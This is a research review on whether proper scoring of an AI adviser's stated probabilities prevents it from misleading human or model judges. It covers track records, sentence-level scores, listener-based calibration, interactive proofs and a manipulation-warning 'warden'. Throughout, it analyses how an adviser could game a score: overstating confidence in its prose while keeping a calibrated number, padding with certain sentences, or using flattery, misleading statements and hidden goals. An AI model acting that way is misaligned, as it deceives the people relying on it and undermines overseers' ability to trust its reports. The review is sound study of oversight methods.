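Hiding the software adviser's explanation from the settler protects the score, but the judge still reads the explanation. The adviser can honestly report 60% and argue so confidently that the judge ends up 95% sure. It then has the lowest expected Brier penalty its belief allows and still receives any reward for persuading the judge. Exaggerating only in the explanation doesn't worsen its expected score the way exaggerating the probability would. Giving the score more weight may therefore just move the overstatement from the number into the explanation.

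The reward that Damani and colleagues used depends only on the answer and the stated probability, so it does not score the wording of the argument. *The Polite Liar* (2025) makes the general objection that a model's confidence figures can be perfectly calibrated while its language projects certainty. In one of its examples, a student asks what caused the Bronze Age collapse. The model gives the leading theory only a 40% probability, but its answer expresses no doubt.

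Supporters of scoring can reply that a stated probability shows the judge how unsure the adviser is. If the adviser says 60%, and the judge trusts that number and knows nothing that the adviser doesn't, the argument gives the judge no reason to move away from 60%, because the adviser has already taken it into account. The judge can check whether the adviser deserves that trust by comparing its past probabilities with what happened. Critics expect judges to follow the argument anyway, because it gives them reasons that a number alone doesn't.

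### What people do with a stated number

An AI adviser's stated certainty has a small effect on people's confidence in their decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 200 people made decisions with AI advice and rated their confidence in those decisions from 1 to 7. The average rating was about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was low. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < .001), but a shift of 0.2 to 0.4 points suggests that people gave little weight to the AI's uncertainty.

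In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people used the explanation more than the certainty. The explanation scored 51.8 on the study's measure of use, the verdict 41.1 and the certainty 31.0. Certainty scored 34.8 among people who received no explanation, and 31.0 or 27.1 among those who received one, depending on the type of explanation. Explanations may draw some attention away from the certainty, although these differences are small. The two works compare the same three conditions, so their participants may overlap.

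*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people who answered questions with AI help. The AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%, so following the argument can also improve a judge's decisions.

Relying more on an AI doesn't always make people more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation, but their accuracy did not change significantly. More persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, and the most extreme ones seemed to reduce it. Readers may therefore find a calm, plausible explanation harder to discount than an obvious sales pitch.

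### When people see the adviser's errors

Research on advice offers more support for track records. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments in which people relied more on human advisers who had been accurate, or whose confidence had matched their accuracy. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) cites evidence that overconfidence irreparably damaged a user's trust in an AI system. Confident advisers can therefore lose credibility, provided people find out about their errors.

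Jones and colleagues' own experiments, published in November 2026, show how much depends on whether people learn the correct answer. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about science, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI model instructed to argue for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, a helpful adviser was always right, a mixed one was right half the time, and an unhelpful one was always wrong. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others never did.

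The table gives the share of participants who adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question. In the first two experiments, participants had little confidence on this question. In the third, they had been right and on average 95% sure, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint that named an answer without giving reasons.

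| Experiment | Participants learned the correct answers | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, conversation | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |

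Participants who learned the answers relied much less on an adviser that had been wrong, but without that feedback, four errors in a row did not reduce reliance. Trust generally started high, before the adviser had shown it was accurate, and fell only when participants saw errors.

Feedback was least helpful when participants knew little about the question. In the first experiment, the adviser that had been wrong four times still persuaded 61% of participants, compared with the roughly 40% who would have switched by chance. Across all four experiments, models were about equally persuasive for true and false answers when people were 50% sure of their own answer. When people were 90% sure, true answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. A judge who needs advice is usually closer to 50% sure than to 90%.

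The third experiment also supports the critics' view that arguments matter. Conversations persuaded 42% of participants overall, compared with 17% for hints, even though every adviser defended a wrong answer.

These advisers gave no probabilities, so the experiments test track records but not scored probabilities. A scored adviser could also mislead judges without hurting its record, which the experiments didn't cover. If the adviser says 60% and is right 60% of the time, its record is perfectly calibrated, even if every judge is 95% confident after reading its arguments. That record may then lead judges to put more trust in its misleading arguments. Judges would notice this only if they recorded their own confidence after reading each argument and compared it with the outcomes.

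### When the judge is a model

In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (August 2026), Zhu, Pan and colleagues reversed the usual roles by having physicians advise AI models, which made the decisions. They used 308 multiple-choice questions about patients. In some tests, the prompt included how many of nine earlier cases the physician had got right.

The physician's claimed track record alone changed the models' decisions. When GPT-4o and the physician disagreed, GPT-4o adopted the physician's answer 0.8% of the time if the physician had been right in none of the nine cases, and 18.8% if the physician had been right in all nine. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 2.4% and 16.6%. Supporters of scoring want a judge to respond to an adviser's record, but a good record also made the physician's errors more persuasive. GPT-4o gave up a right answer for the physician's wrong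 one in 12.0% of cases after a perfect record, and in 3.1% when the prompt mentioned no record.

Arguments had a larger effect. GPT-4o switched away from a right answer in 1.2% of cases when it was given only a wrong answer, and in 31.2% when the wrong answer came with a fabricated justification. Giving it the right answer corrected 19.6% of its errors without a justification and 93.5% with a valid one. The model often could not distinguish valid justifications from fabricated ones, so neither always trusting arguments nor always distrusting them would have worked well.

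GPT-4o's stated confidence was a poor guide to its errors. In high-risk cases where the physician had a perfect record and the prompt put confidence in the evidence at 95%, the model's stated confidence averaged 91.5 after a wrong decision and 92.0 after a right one. When the prompt gave 55% instead, the averages were 72.1 and 77.2. The model's stated confidence depended much more on the figure in the prompt than on whether its decision was right. Changing that figure barely affected how often the physician talked the model out of a right answer (14.0% at 55% and 15.6% at 95%).

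In a separate test, valid justifications widened the gap between confidence in right and wrong decisions to as much as 11.5 points. The study shows that a persuaded model can pass on an error with a stated confidence that doesn't reveal it. But nobody had trained GPT-4o on a proper score for this task, so the study doesn't show that scored confidence would fail in the same way.

### Scoring every sentence

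One way to bind the text is to make the adviser state a confidence for each sentence and score them all. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained models to add a number from 0 to 10 after every sentence. If a grader gives a sentence a factuality score *f*, and the model's confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is *c*, the reward rises with

*f* ln *c* + (1 − *f*) ln(1 − *c*),

averaged over the sentences. This is the log score, extended to sentences that are partly true. The model does best by reporting the factuality score it expects.

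In one test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct rated sentences in fixed texts, and GPT-4o graded the sentences against web pages. Training with this reward lowered the Brier penalty from 0.108 to 0.057 on topics like those in training, and from 0.209 to 0.085 on biographies. When the trained models wrote their own texts, length and factual accuracy stayed about the same.

The main weakness is that a set of true sentences can still mislead. The software adviser might say that the change comes with forty tests, that its author has fixed similar bugs, and that every existing test passes. It could honestly give each statement 99% and leave out that none of the tests touches the database. Averaging the scores also rewards padding. A single sentence at 60% has an expected log score of −0.67, but adding nine sentences that are certainly true raises the average to −0.07. Zhang and colleagues also rewarded informativeness,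 which may explain why their models did not exploit this.

Jones and colleagues' transcripts suggest that an adviser penalised for false statements might turn to flattery and misleading statements instead. Each was associated with about 50% higher odds of successful persuasion, although that doesn't prove that they caused it. Flattery often contains no factual claim to score. Misleading statements are difficult to identify, and the study's raters agreed less about them than about any other category. Misleading statements almost never appeared without false ones in these conversations, but the advisers were allowed to lie, so they didn't need to rely on merely misleading statements.

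Zhang and colleagues report no test of what readers came to believe. In one of their two training methods, a copy of the model supplied the factuality scores, which again raises the problem of advisers influencing those who settle claims.

### Scoring what the listener comes to believe

LACIE addresses the whole impression that a response makes. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had a model write ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. Software removed the answer itself from each response, so a second model, the listener, had to accept or reject the response mainly by how sure its wording sounded. The researchers then trained the first model to prefer accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones over rejected right answers, and to prefer all of these over accepted wrong answers.

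Five people then judged answers from Mistral-7B before and after this training, and the researchers left out questions whose answers the judges already knew. The judges accepted 32 of 42 wrong answers before training and 17 of 41 afterwards. They accepted about as many right answers after training (30 of 37) as before (31 of 37).

This is direct evidence that training on a listener's reaction can reduce people's false beliefs, but the test was small. Part of the gain probably came from the model giving no answer more often, since "I don't know" can hardly mislead people. In a larger automatic test, the same model's rate of giving no answer rose from 0.8% to 25%. The trained model also sometimes took a more authoritative tone when it was right, and its confident answers often stressed how obvious the question was.

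Training on acceptance also teaches an adviser to judge whether an answer's probability of being right is above a threshold, but not to convey the probability itself. Suppose the adviser scores 1 when a right answer is accepted or a wrong one is rejected, ½ when a right answer is rejected, and 0 when a wrong one is accepted. If an answer is right with probability *p*, wording that gets it accepted scores *p* on average, and wording that gets it rejected scores 1 − *p*/2. The adviser therefore gains by sounding convincing whenever *p* is above two thirds, and has no reason to make 70% sound different from 99%.

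*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) removes the threshold by applying a strictly proper score to the forecast the reader makes after reading the text. The adviser then gets its best expected score when the reader's forecast matches the adviser's own belief. If the adviser believes 60%, prose that leads the reader to forecast 95% lowers its expected score as much as stating 95% outright would.

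Scoring an adviser on the judge's final belief can make its stated number less honest. If a wary judge starts at 50% and moves only halfway towards the adviser's number, an adviser that believes 60% has to say 70% to bring the judge to 60%. Anyone else who takes the 70% at face value will be misled. A developer could avoid this by scoring the stated number and the judge's belief separately, so that the adviser would have to persuade the judge through its explanation instead of by inflating the number.

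Readers also interpret the same words differently. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, therefore treat a phrase such as "probably" as a range of perceived probabilities. They rewrite finished text so that its wording matches a calibrated confidence, which improved calibration by up to 58% on questions like those used to fit the method. If a phrase leaves readers at 60% on average with a standard deviation of 15 points, the spread adds 0.0225 to their expected Brier penalty, as much as if all of them had ended 15 points too high. Stating a number avoids most of that increase, provided that readers use it.

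Training requires thousands of reader reactions, so the readers will mostly be models. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models and people differ significantly in how persuasive they find a message. An adviser could therefore learn to inform a model correctly and still mislead a person.

### Accepting only what passes a check

A third approach gives the prose no weight at all. In the September 2026 protocol of *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a person questions a model about a fixed claim and accepts the claim only after enough checks have passed. Suppose that a false claim passes a check with probability at most *q* when the person carries it out correctly, and that the person does so with probability at least *c*. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

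1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The judge starts with an evidence value of 1 and divides it by this bound after each pass. The judge rejects the claim after one failed check. To keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%, the judge accepts only when the value reaches 20. If *q* is ½ and the judge makes no mistakes, each pass doubles the value, so five passes are enough. A false claim would pass all five at most once in 32 times.

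The paper's worked example checks the product of two large matrices by multiplying both sides of the equation by random vectors, which takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. Allowing for a small chance of error by the model and the person, five checks accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time.

Many claims have no such shortcut. If a conference schedule must meet 100 requirements, checking one at random may have only a 1% chance of finding a lone conflict. If the organiser carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, the rule requires 332 passed checks. Checking the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and, if the organiser's mistakes were independent, would miss a lone conflict about 1% of the time.

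The judge's mistakes can also allow persuasion to affect the decision. The guarantee requires *c* to hold even when the model presents accurate records in a way that makes them hard to check, and nobody has measured *c* for people facing such a model. The protocol also ends in acceptance or rejection, so it can't give the judge a probability, such as a 60% chance that a change will work. It suits claims that the judge can check before deciding, while a scored probability is most useful for claims that only later events will settle.

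In the paper's simulations, which prescribed no checks, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 and decided for itself when to accept an answer. On graduate-level science questions, it accepted 14.9% of false initial answers and 66.9% of true ones without revision. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32.1% of false answers and only 25.0% of true ones. The simulations show the need for an acceptance rule, but they did not test the paper's rule and involved no people.

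### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have compared the same advisers and judges with and without scored probabilities. Such an experiment would have to separate the effect of scoring, which changes what the adviser writes, from the effect of showing the number, which changes what the judge reads. Researchers could train two copies of a model to win a judge's agreement and have both state a probability. Only one copy would receive a Brier penalty on that probability, based on answers that neither the adviser nor the judge can influence. Each copy would then advise people who can't answer the questions themselves. Half would see the number, and the other half would see the same text without it.

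The judges' error is the Brier penalty on their final probabilities. Researchers would need roughly 565 judgments in each of two groups to detect a difference of 0.05 between them 80% of the time, assuming that individual penalties have a standard deviation of 0.3. They would need more if each person gave several judgments.

Both the adviser's stated probability and its prose can overstate its confidence, so researchers need to measure them separately. They could compare the stated probability with that of a third copy of the adviser trained only for accuracy. To measure overstatement in the prose, they could remove every probability from the text and ask new readers how likely the claim seems. If readers found the claim more likely after reading the scored adviser's text than after reading the unscored adviser's, although both advisers held the same beliefs, scoring would have pushed the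 overstatement into the prose.

Supporters expect people who see an honest 60% to end up about 60% confident, even when people who read the argument without it end up 90% confident, while critics expect little difference. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that the number may help only people who regularly learn the correct answers, so half of each group should receive that feedback to test this.

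The study by Wachowiak and colleagues comes closest in form. 120 people made decisions about hiring, file access, business strategy and investment while talking to an AI model. The model had a hidden goal in half of each person's decisions. Some participants also received private warnings from a weaker model, the warden, which checked the conversation for signs of manipulation.

The warnings reduced the manipulative model's success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%. They also reduced the success rate of honest assistants by 8.6 percentage points, partly because the warden misclassified ordinary discussion of trade-offs as steering. A message from outside a persuasive argument can therefore stop some people from following it. But the warden's messages included reasons and responded to what the adviser had just said, and a bare probability such as 60% has neither feature. To test whether the number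 alone is enough, a study could add a group in which a second model only repeats the adviser's number after each argument.
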